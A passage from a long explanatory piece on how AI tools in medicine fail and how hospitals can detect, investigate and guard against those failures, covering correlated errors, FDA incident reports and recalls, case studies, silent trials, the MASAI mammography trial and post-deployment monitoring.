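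Language models are another source of shared errors, because many products run on a few base models from large developers. If a base model tends to leave negative findings out of summaries, a hospital's note-writing tool and a GP's referral tool built on it may both do so, even if they come from different companies.

### The evidence on correlated errors

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, showed mathematically that employers ranking the same job applicants can make worse hires overall if they all use one algorithm, even when it is more accurate than any employer's own judgement. When employers judge separately, one may recognise a good applicant whom another has underrated, and a common ranking removes that chance. Hospitals do not compete for patients in this way, so the result does not carry over directly. But a patient who seeks a second opinion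 also relies on a judgement that can differ from the first.

In experiments, Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data consistently increased homogenisation, while sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used 11 datasets to examine commercial systems that process text, images and speech. More people got wrong results from every available system than independent errors would explain, and improvements to individual systems rarely helped these people. In a separate analysis of skin images, the models' shared failures differed by skin tone in a way that dermatologists' failures did not.

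Language models seem to have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, chance alone would produce a match about a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

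A better model makes fewer errors, so it may put fewer patients at risk, but the errors that remain may be the ones a second model is least likely to catch. These studies mostly used general benchmarks, so a hospital that wants one product to check another would have to run both on the same local cases and count how many both get wrong.

### What a common model makes easier

A shared model also has advantages. If fifty hospitals each had their own faulty program, each would have to find and fix its own fault, and small hospitals might never find theirs.

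Pooled data can reveal changes too small to detect at a single site. The VA model's false-positive rate rose by about a third of a percentage point. In a clinic with 10,000 patients, chance alone would typically move that rate by about 0.4 points between two years, which would hide the change. Among five million veterans, chance would typically move it by about 0.02 points.

A company can also repair a shared model once for every hospital that uses it. After Obermeyer and colleagues reported the bias in the cost score, its manufacturer confirmed the problem in the records of about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new version. In tests, predicting a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. A hospital with its own small program would lack the records to do this and, in most cases, the staff.

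But the ability to correct a model everywhere does not mean that anyone will. Hospitals have to install Epic's second version and prepare their own data for it, which may be one reason so many still used the first in 2025. Any new fault in a central update would also reach every customer at once.

Local training should make hospitals less likely to share exactly the same errors, and the second Epic model did perform better than the first. But each hospital then has a slightly different model, so test results from one hospital are less informative about the others, and the company can no longer fix them all by replacing one set of parameters.

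### Treating model failures as a public-health problem

*Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* proposes that health services prepare for failures of widely used models much as they prepare for disease outbreaks. It argues that such failures can affect whole populations, spread through shared systems, harm some groups more than others, stay hidden for a long time, and require a response that no single hospital can organise.

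The paper's plan has three levels. Before deployment, independent teams would test an important model at several different kinds of hospital, and contracts would give buyers access to performance data and a way to return to an earlier version. During use, a network of "sentinel" health systems would watch for problems by combining routine statistics with reports from staff and companies. The paper suggests starting with five to ten varied health systems and a few high-impact tools. The health systems would share standardised results but not patients' records. After a failure, the hospitals and the company would suspend or replace the model, find out which patients it had affected, and share what they learned.

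The paper qualifies its comparison with disease. A faulty model does not copy itself between hospitals, because each hospital has to buy it or switch it on, and the equivalent of quarantine is withdrawing the software. The paper recommends this level of preparation only for models that are widespread, important to care and hard to observe. It also says that nobody has tested the proposed institutions or worked out their costs. Small developers and hospitals might struggle with the extra requirements.

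The most valuable part of the idea is requiring hospitals to count exposed patients and define failure in the same way. Without this, no one can say how many people the first sepsis model affected. But agreeing on a definition will be hard. The Mass General Brigham study got three different results for one model on the same patients, so ten hospitals that each define sepsis differently could raise a false alarm about a model or miss a real fault.

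The paper also argues that an observatory could have exposed the sepsis model's weakness earlier than any single institution could. That is possible, but one university found it using its own records. Hospitals lacked an independent test of the model before they switched it on, which the first level of the plan would require. A network would have added a measure of how much the results varied from one hospital to another.

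The VA already had much of what the proposal recommends, including a single model, national records and authority over its own clinics. Even so, it took about five years for its increase in false positives to appear in a published analysis. At Michigan, by contrast, nurses' complaints led the hospital to pause its alerts within a month, long before anyone had pooled the figures from 24 hospitals. A sentinel network would therefore need people with the authority to act on a warning, and a quick way for staff to raise one. Its organisers could first test it on old data by entering the sepsis scores from 2018 and 2019 month by month and measuring how soon the network would have issued a warning.

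## Incident reports, recalls and investigations

Researchers found most of those faults by analysing the records of thousands of patients. An incident report starts with a single event, when somebody notices that something went wrong, suspects a device, and tells an organisation that collects such reports. The report can show how one wrong output reached one patient, which an error rate cannot, but many events are never reported.

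### From an event to a report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and keeps a public database of reports about them, called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must by law report certain events, and anyone else may report voluntarily. Even when nobody was hurt, a manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*).

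Suppose the chest X-ray software marks a film as clear, and another hospital finds the patient's cancer nine months later. Before anyone can report the software, a doctor must first check the old film and see that the tumour was visible. Second, the doctor must find out that software had marked the film, which the radiologist's report may not mention. Third, the doctor must regard the miss as a device problem as well as a human one. Fourth, the doctor must know where to send a report and find time to write it. If each step happened half the time (an invented figure), only 1 in 16 such misses would reach the FDA.

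*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives similar reasons why problems with medical devices in general go unreported. Staff do not connect the event with the device, do not know how to report it, or work in a culture where reporting is rare.

Even people who work in patient safety may be unable to tell whether an AI output was wrong. ECRI (2026), an American nonprofit that tests medical technology and collects safety reports, surveyed 124 people, most responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are percentages of respondents, not outputs, so they do not measure how often the tools are wrong.

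Respondents most often encountered ambient scribes (37%), which listen to consultations and draft the notes. US medical device rules generally do not cover this kind of software, so a false sentence in a patient's notes would not normally lead to a report in MAUDE.

### What the reports describe

A search of MAUDE for January 2015 to October 2021 found 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 43 (16%) described harm to a patient, 175 (66%) a hazard that could have caused harm in other circumstances, and 11 (4%) a near miss.

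The 16% is the share of reports that described harm, not the share of AI errors that harm patients. Of the 266 reports, 184 concerned one model of mammography machine, and most of its problems were mechanical. In 29 of the 43 reports of harm, the patient had extra X-rays because a scan failed, was struck or hurt by a moving part, or felt an electric shock. The machines contained AI, but there is little reason to think it caused these injuries. The main problem was a wrong result from an algorithm in only 25 of the 266 reports.

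One of those 25 involved software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. It gave reassuring results for a patient who had just had a heart attack. A second analysis indicated a serious blockage, and doctors carried out an emergency procedure to open the artery. The report left out whether the first result had delayed the patient's treatment.

Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports, hospitals and other facilities submitted 11, and voluntary reporters submitted 14, so the company whose product is under suspicion usually writes the account. In five reports, people having a heart attack got a "normal sinus rhythm" result from a home heart monitor. One, who had a completely blocked artery, delayed going to hospital because of the result. The monitor detects irregular rhythms and cannot detect heart attacks, so the manufacturer attributed the events to user error.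 That patient's result may have been correct, but the patient took it to mean much more than it did.

Reports of problems with how people used a device were about four times as likely to involve harm as reports of problems with the device itself (10 of 18, compared with 33 of 248). Manufacturers have to report many malfunctions that hurt nobody but may never hear of a user's harmless mistake, so this difference does not establish that use problems are four times as dangerous.

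Later searches found more reports, but these added little information. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Of these, 594 (63%) involved two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor. No report gave the location of the event, 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Information about the reporter and the date was missing less often from reports on other devices.

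Both deaths among the 943 reports were of people who used the glucose monitor. The company recorded that one death was unrelated to the device. In the other case, the family member who called gave no indication that the device was involved. A count of deaths based on the database's categories would include both.

Incident reports often lack the information needed to tell whether AI contributed to an event. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports about AI devices and judged that AI might have contributed in 108 (25%). Another 148 (35%) contained too little information to judge.

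These counts cannot be converted into a rate of harm because MAUDE does not record how many times people used each device. Ten injuries would be alarming in a thousand uses but might not be in ten million. Babic and colleagues add that a product may appear often because its manufacturer is unusually careful to report.

### Why two recall counts differ

In a recall, a company corrects a product or removes it from use. For software, this may mean an update or a warning, so hospitals can sometimes keep using the product.

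*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a count from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

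| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices examined | 950 | 903 |
| Recalls up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Devices recalled at least once | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Total recalls | 182 | Each device counted once |

The figures of 182 and 43 differ mainly because Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall and a device, so a recall that covered five devices would add five to the total. Counted by device, the figures are 60 and 43. The later search and the longer list probably explain part of that gap, and differences in how the researchers matched device names to recalls may explain the rest.

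A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers from Lee and colleagues. But the numbers came from public records, so other researchers can repeat the count.

Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. This category is the closest to a wrong AI output, but it could also include errors caused by a faulty sensor. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of products combining software with equipment had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. Many recalls of "AI devices" may therefore concern the equipment around the AI.

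Lee and colleagues emphasise that 43% of recalls came within a year of the device's clearance for sale, about double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. Timing could explain part of this, since a device cleared in 2024 could have had only an early recall. Their estimates of recalls over time are more informative. About 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five.

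The problem may continue after a recall begins. When Lee and colleagues ended their search, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

Ren and colleagues recorded whether anyone had ever reported a problem with how people used a device, not why the company recalled it. Twelve of the 43 recalled devices had such a report, but the report could have been unrelated to the recall or come after it. These data therefore don't support their conclusion that usage problems most often triggered recalls.

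For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues also found no matching report in MAUDE and no safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. Some matches may have been missed because names differed. Even so, someone watching only those sources could have had no warning about half of the devices that companies later recalled.

Recalls cannot give a rate of harm either. A company may recall a product before anyone is hurt, and an undiscovered fault can injure people without a recall. The number of recalled units does not help much, because one unit might be a single sensor and another a copy of software that reads every X-ray in a hospital. Faulty X-ray software in fifty hospitals would count as one recalled device, however many patients it had affected.

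### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The company says the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

Reuters investigated the TruDi system in February 2026. In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it had received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were.

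Those figures average roughly 3 reports a year before the change and 25 a year after it. If surgeons used TruDi about nine times as often in the later period, reports could have risen that much with no change in the risk per operation. Staff may also have become more likely to report problems. The increase is a reason to investigate, but measuring the risk would require the number of operations in each period.

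Two patients who had strokes have sued. In June 2022, a surgeon in Texas inflated a small balloon to widen the opening of one of Erin Ralph's sinuses. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi misdirected the surgeon and that he injured a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. A clot formed, and it became clear after she left hospital that she had had a stroke. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the artery. Reuters could not see those records because a court order protects them.

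In May 2023, the same surgeon used TruDi in the same type of operation on Donna Fernihough. She alleges in a lawsuit that a carotid artery burst and that she had a stroke that day. She also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted to add AI as a marketing tool.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and argues that it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. It said the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Both lawsuits were ongoing when Reuters published its report.

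Integra is right about the limits of the reports. They do not establish that the screen showed a wrong position, or that the AI would have been responsible if it did. Acclarent says the AI maps anatomy and plans a path; other parts of the system may track the instrument. The reports also cannot show whether the surgeon relied on the screen, or whether the injury would have happened anyway, since surgeons can damage this artery without a navigation system. The two operations involved the same surgeon, procedure and device, so their similarity does not identify the software as the cause.

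But these gaps do not rule out a device fault. To determine whether there was one, an investigator would need the system's logs from each operation, the software version, the scans the system used, and a comparison between the position shown on the screen and the place where the artery was injured.

### A false diagnosis of diabetes

A less serious case in England is easier to trace from the AI's output to its effect on the patient. In July 2025, Fortune reported that a man in London had been invited to diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes.

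One patient's GP practice used an AI tool called Annie, made by Anima Health, to help summarise documents for patients' records. He had been ill with tonsillitis, but the summary in his record described suspected heart disease and type 2 diabetes. It also named a hospital that does not exist, in "Health City".

A member of staff was supposed to check the summary and noticed the mistakes. The National Health Service told Fortune that this person began to correct the text, became distracted, and saved the original version. The false diagnosis stayed in the record. Screening services in England use diabetes diagnoses in GP records to identify people to invite, so the invitation presumably followed from that entry.

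This transmitted error crossed from one organisation to another. The screening service had no reason to doubt the diagnosis because it would have looked the same as a correct one. The patient could recognise the mistake because he knew he did not have diabetes. He would have had more trouble spotting a false kidney test result or a slightly wrong dose.

The check at the practice failed even though the person checking found the error. Most of the experiments with clinicians measured whether they gave the right answer after seeing wrong advice. In a real clinic, someone also has to make sure the correction replaces the wrong text.

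The official explanation, a one-off human error, accounts for the wrong version being saved but not for the fictional hospital in the draft. If the software caused that, other practices using the same tool could have had similar drafts, and their staff might have corrected them without telling anyone.

### Reconstructing an incident

Both cases show what information an investigator needs, and much of it may be lost if nobody saves it early. Suppose a hospital investigates why its software marked an X-ray as clear when the patient had cancer.

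The investigator starts with a timeline of when the software marked the film, when the radiologist opened it and signed the report, and when the GP read the report. The order can rule out some explanations. For example, if the radiologist signed before the mark arrived, the mark cannot have influenced the report.

The investigator also needs the model version, its settings and the exact file it received, so that the hospital can run the film again. If the software makes the same error, other patients may be at risk from the same fault. If it now marks the film as abnormal, the original file may have been incomplete, or the company may have changed the software since. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so rerunning one cannot replace a saved copy of its original output.

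A record of the output does not show what the radiologist saw. The mark might have been on a second screen or hidden behind another window. The investigator has to check the display and ask the radiologist, preferably soon, what they noticed and why they accepted the output.

Working out what would have happened otherwise is the hardest part, because the outcome can be compared with two alternatives. If the software had marked the film correctly, the patient would probably have had a CT within days, but if the hospital had not had the software at all, the radiologist might still have missed the tumour. The software's mistake could therefore have deprived the patient of a chance of earlier treatment without leaving them worse off than if the hospital had never bought it.

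Hindsight makes this comparison harder because a tumour is easier to see once the reader knows it is there. The hospital could mix the film with others and ask several radiologists who do not know the outcome to read it with and without the software's mark.

### Morbidity and mortality reviews for AI

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review deaths and complications to learn from them without blaming individuals. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose a version for errors and near misses involving AI.

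A clinician would first record the facts available on the ward, including the tool, the input, the output, what a safe output would have been, and how someone noticed the problem. An investigator would add the model version, logs and other technical details where possible. If these are missing, the review would still go ahead, but the investigator would record the gap as a weakness the hospital may need to fix. Each review would end with a corrective action, a person responsible and a deadline.

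The reviewers classify each event in four parts. Applied to the false diabetes record, the classification might look like this:

| Part | Meaning | The diabetes record |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that exposed the weakness | A distracted member of staff is correcting an AI draft |
| Mechanism | How the AI or the work around it created the risk | The draft contains a false diagnosis, and the system lets staff save it unchanged |
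| Clinical pathway | How it affected care | The record lists diabetes, and a screening service invites the patient |
| Corrective action | What should change | Staff confirm each new diagnosis against the original document before saving, and the company investigates the invented text |

The scheme discourages reviewers from choosing between "the AI was wrong" and "the human was careless", since both belong in the table. But another reviewer could reasonably list the false diagnosis as the trigger and the saving mistake as the mechanism. Hospitals that divide events differently will have trouble comparing them.

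Mui and colleagues tested the scheme on five illustrative cases, all about medicines. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications, but the cases were short and clear, and the clinicians' initials match those of two of the paper's authors. A better test would use incomplete records of real events and reviewers who had not helped to design the scheme. The scheme's four parts also do not cover what would have happened without the AI, so reviewers could assign a sensible corrective action without knowing whether the AI had harmed the patient.

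### Five analyses of one ultrasound failure

*Patient misidentification and data integrity risks in ultrasound imaging* (Osei-Donkor, Hassoun and Jabin, 2026) gives a fuller reconstruction. The problem arose on a delivery ward in Sweden and involved ordinary booking, scanning and storage systems, not AI.

Staff sometimes scanned patients who had no booking, especially in urgent cases. These patients were missing from the scanner's worklist, so staff typed in their details by hand. The scanner created its own examination number and put it in the patient identity field. The storage system could not process the scan and kept it in temporary storage until somebody corrected it. Neither system gave a clear warning. Some scans ended up under the wrong person when staff had not checked the patient's identity. The records contained no confirmed cases of patient harm.

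Osei-Donkor and colleagues applied five methods to this failure:

- A classification of health IT problems separated users' mistakes from faults in the software and the machines.
- A patient-safety classification added causes such as time pressure, and kept possible harm apart from what had actually happened.
- An 18-step model of medical imaging located the start of the problem at booking (step 3). The scan was already unverified by the time of transfer (step 8), but staff noticed only when they tried to find it (step 10).
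- A short root cause analysis distinguished active failures, such as skipping the worklist, from latent conditions, such as the lack of a warning.
- A risk table ranked the failures, with choosing the wrong patient at the top, and matched each to possible safeguards.

The 18-step model is probably the most useful of these for AI incidents, because it separates where an error begins from where somebody notices it. An investigator who looked only at step 10 might blame the archive. Similarly, a wrong AI output may start with a scan that was mislabelled long before the AI processed it.

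Agreement among the five methods adds little confidence in the explanation. All five relied on the same two documents, an account by frontline staff and a summary of the hospital's investigation, so any mistake in those documents would affect every method. The researchers did not interview staff or watch them work. The hospital had already recommended many of the same measures, including clearer warnings and limits on bypassing the worklist.

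The hospital's first remedy is more informative. The hospital reminded staff of the correct procedure and followed up with those who had made mistakes. This reduced the problem but did not end it, presumably because the systems still let scans through without a valid booking. Nobody had tested the proposed technical safeguards when the report appeared.

### ECRI's reporting network

ECRI has run its Problem Reporting Network since 1972. Anyone in healthcare can use it to report a problem with a device or other technology, confidentially and for free. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate, tell the person who reported the problem what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a risk.

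In August 2026 ECRI added a reporting channel for AI errors. It accepts reports about AI tools as well as AI-enabled medical devices, so it could collect cases like the false diabetes record that have no obvious place in MAUDE. ECRI also asks for reports of errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. It follows up with each reporter, which should help it get the kinds of details missing from the FDA's reports, provided the hospital has kept them.

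Reporting to the network is voluntary, so it will miss errors that nobody recognises, and it will not produce an error rate. ECRI does not appear to have published any findings from the new route as of early December 2026.

A separate project may provide some of the missing denominators. On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to analyse 12 months of data on how AI devices perform in American hospitals, test some of the devices itself, and publish the results. If the hospitals count every use of a device as well as its errors, researchers could calculate error rates that MAUDE cannot provide. To let researchers calculate rates of harm, the hospitals would also have to follow up the patients. ECRI plans to recruit hospitals until March 2027.

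## Safeguards: testing, monitoring, withdrawal and look-back

An investigation begins after an error has reached someone. Hospitals have earlier chances to stop an error: before staff start using a tool, when they receive an output, and while the tool is in routine use. If hospitals miss those chances, they can still withdraw the tool and look for affected patients.

### Testing on local patients

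A hospital considering the chest X-ray software can first run it on its own old films and compare the marks with each patient's later diagnosis. This local validation can protect the hospital's own patients from a shared-cause failure, but other hospitals benefit only if they hear the result. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first Epic sepsis model without an independent test of this kind.

The main burden is staff time, because staff have to establish the right answer for every film. The number of films also limits what the test can show. If the software misses 10 of 100 known tumours, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. In the earlier example, only 20 of every 1,000 abnormal films showed a tumour behind the heart, so a sample of 100 abnormal films would contain about two. The hospital would have to collect such films deliberately to find the blind spot, and it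 would need a reason to suspect one before doing so.

### The silent trial

Local validation on old films can miss a fault in the connection that delivers new ones, because old films often reach the software by a different route. A silent trial tests that connection by running the model on current patients while hiding its outputs from the clinicians who treat them.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a fault found during a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The team's model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage that would need surgery. In the trial, it classified every kidney as blocked.

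| Version and test | AUC | Blocked kidneys found | Other kidneys correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, held-back old images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original model, first silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Adjusted for age and side of the body | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Adjusted, with images converted to the old format | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Retrained, second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

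Most of the problem came from the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, a difference a person might barely notice when looking at them. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right, but adjusting for age and side barely helped.

Doctors would probably have noticed within days that a live model was flagging everyone. They might have taken much longer if just one make of scanner had produced the wrong format. Even the retrained model wrongly flagged 46% of the kidneys that did not need surgery, which the hospital would want to know before letting the model influence care.

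A silent trial delays any benefit from the tool and needs people to collect outputs and outcomes. In the United States it also typically needs an ethics review and a formal decision on whether the software is a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. The trial cannot show how staff will react to the outputs. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in England's National Health Service and counts the absence of automation bias as one of its safety advantages. That advantage lasts only as long as the trial, which does not measure how much radiologists will rely on the software afterwards. The English team used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

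Many silent trials measure less than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples. Most reported the AUC or similar statistics, but far fewer checked the AI's outputs against what clinicians found in the same patients. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), there were no formal guidelines for these trials in February 2026, although an international project was writing some.

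### Abstention and confirmatory tests

Once a tool is in use, it can decline to answer when an input looks unfamiliar, which developers call abstention. The simplest version checks the input itself. Software that accepted only JPEG files would have stopped the Toronto fault at the first patient. A more general version estimates how uncertain the model is about each case and sends the doubtful ones to a person. Both can limit a shared-cause failure at every site if the fault makes the inputs look odd or the model less confident.

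*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested the general version on images from cameras inside the digestive tract, including images with a different resolution from the training images.

| | Model answers every case | Model answers only its most confident quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.3% | 85.2% |
| Abnormal images found | 46.1% | 61.1% |
| Normal images cleared | 84.5% | 98.5% |

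The paper's figures imply that about 18% of the model's confident "normal" answers were wrong, so its conclusion that abstention reliably picks out normal cases seems too generous. That share would be lower in a clinic where fewer images show disease. When the test images were a random sample from the same collection as the training images, the most confident quarter contained no errors. The model's confidence was therefore least reliable after the images changed, which is when a hospital would most need it. Abstention also leaves experts with a heavy workload, since they have to read the remaining three-quarters.

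A confirmatory test is a stronger safeguard because it adds new information. A CT scan that rules out a false alarm can also stop the false finding from being repeated in letters and referrals. However, the scan costs money, exposes the patient to radiation and takes up a place in the queue. Patients whom the software wrongly clears depend on a rule that doesn't rely on its result, such as offering a CT to anyone at high risk whose cough persists.

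### Double reading and the MASAI trial

Breast screening has long used a second reader for every patient. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus meeting or an arbitrator may settle the result, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains. Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, mostly on women without cancer, and screening programmes are short of radiologists. It also misses many cancers; *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German detection rates of 70–72%.

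AI can join this process in two different ways. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, which the same paper describes, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to the consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. If the AI misses a cancer, two radiologists still read the mammogram, and a false alarm takes up some of the meeting's time.

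The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI to reduce the amount of reading radiologists did. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. An AI miss can therefore remove a safeguard, because only one radiologist reads the mammogram if a cancer gets a low score. That radiologist may also not be an independent check, because the lack of a mark could influence their judgment.

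Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The main outcome was interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of these cancers were visible on the mammogram, and others grew later.

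| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The university also claims "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, but the difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers, since its results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

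The higher detection rate was statistically significant. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11. Many of the extra cancers were therefore probably slower-growing. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some cancers that would never have caused trouble. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first possibility because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds would provide better evidence, because fewer cancers should appear in them if AI brings diagnoses forward.

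MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with this software can replace two for most mammograms. It does not support letting the software read mammograms alone, because a radiologist looked at every image. The researchers also approached the change in stages, and Sánchez describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which checked that cancer detection had not fallen and found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

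### Monitoring a tool in use

A tool can pass all these tests and later get worse, so a hospital can monitor what the tool receives, what it puts out, how staff respond and what happens to patients. Inputs and outputs are visible immediately. A daily count of flagged cases would have revealed the Toronto fault on the first day, but it would hardly change if the software missed a few tumours behind the heart.

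*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four tools at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table compares the tools' results in tests before deployment with their results from the seventh month onwards.

| What the tool predicts | AUC | Calibration slope | Time until the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|
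| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| A bad outcome after a CT or MR scan | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 | 7–30 days |

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20% of them should develop it. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. In the first six months, the AUC of the two acute-care tools fell by only 0.01, but their slopes dropped below 0.9. Wrong risk estimates can push patients over or under the threshold for an alert, and a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have noticed the problem late.

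Calibration tended to be worse when more inputs were missing or data arrived late, for example when laboratory results were still pending. Staff can check for both problems without waiting for outcomes. In the two tools that recorded how often staff acknowledged or overrode warnings, these rates had little connection with calibration. They were therefore a poor way to detect miscalibration, though overrides can still reveal annoyance or distrust.

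Kopanitsa studied one organisation and did not track harm to patients. The links with missing data are correlations, so fixing the data supply might not have fully restored the predictions.

### How long it takes to notice a rare error

Monitoring outcomes is slow because rare errors provide few cases to count, and small counts vary by chance. In the earlier example, 8 missed cases a month got past the radiologists at each hospital. Suppose a software update raises the average to 10. A monthly count that averages 8 typically varies by about 3 (the square root of 8) by chance alone, so a month with 10 is weak evidence that anything has changed.

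The extra cases add up steadily, while chance variation grows only with the square root of time. If the hospital raises an alarm once the excess is k times the typical chance variation, the expected time to detection is

T = L + (k² × b) ÷ (N × d²)

where b is the usual monthly count at each hospital, d is the monthly increase, N is the number of hospitals that pool their counts, and L is the delay before a missed case comes to light. Setting k at 3 keeps false alarms uncommon. With b = 8 and d = 2, a single hospital needs 18 months of counts. The table assumes that missed cases take six months to come to light and that all fifty hospitals install the update.

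| | Time spent counting | Total time to detection | Extra missed cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital counts alone | 18 months | 24 months | 2,400 |
| Fifty hospitals pool their counts | 11 days | Just over 6 months | About 640 |

Pooling removes nearly all the counting time but none of the initial delay. The size of the fault, d, affects the counting time more than the number of hospitals does, because d is squared. If the update added one missed case a month instead of two, a single hospital would need six years of counts.

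Pooling can also hide a local fault. If only one of the fifty hospitals had the problem, its two extra cases would be hard to notice in a normal total of 400, and detecting them from the pooled count would take 75 years. A network therefore has to examine each hospital's figures as well as the total.

To shorten the initial delay, a hospital can test every new version of the software on a fixed set of films with known answers before staff use it. Since the films stay the same, any new miss must come from the software. This check takes hours instead of months, but it cannot detect a change in patients or scanners. To detect those changes, radiologists can re-read a random sample of recent films that the software marked as clear, though most of these re-reads will find no tumour.

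### Version records and rollback

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software-version updates. An update can change care even when it improves the model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography program on the same task. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, which sends only top scores to two radiologists, the share of these cancers that went to a single reader would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. A worse update could raise that share without any change in the rule.

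MASAI used version 1.7 of the Transpara software, so its results apply most directly to that version. A screening programme that installs a later version needs evidence that its scores work as well with the same rule.

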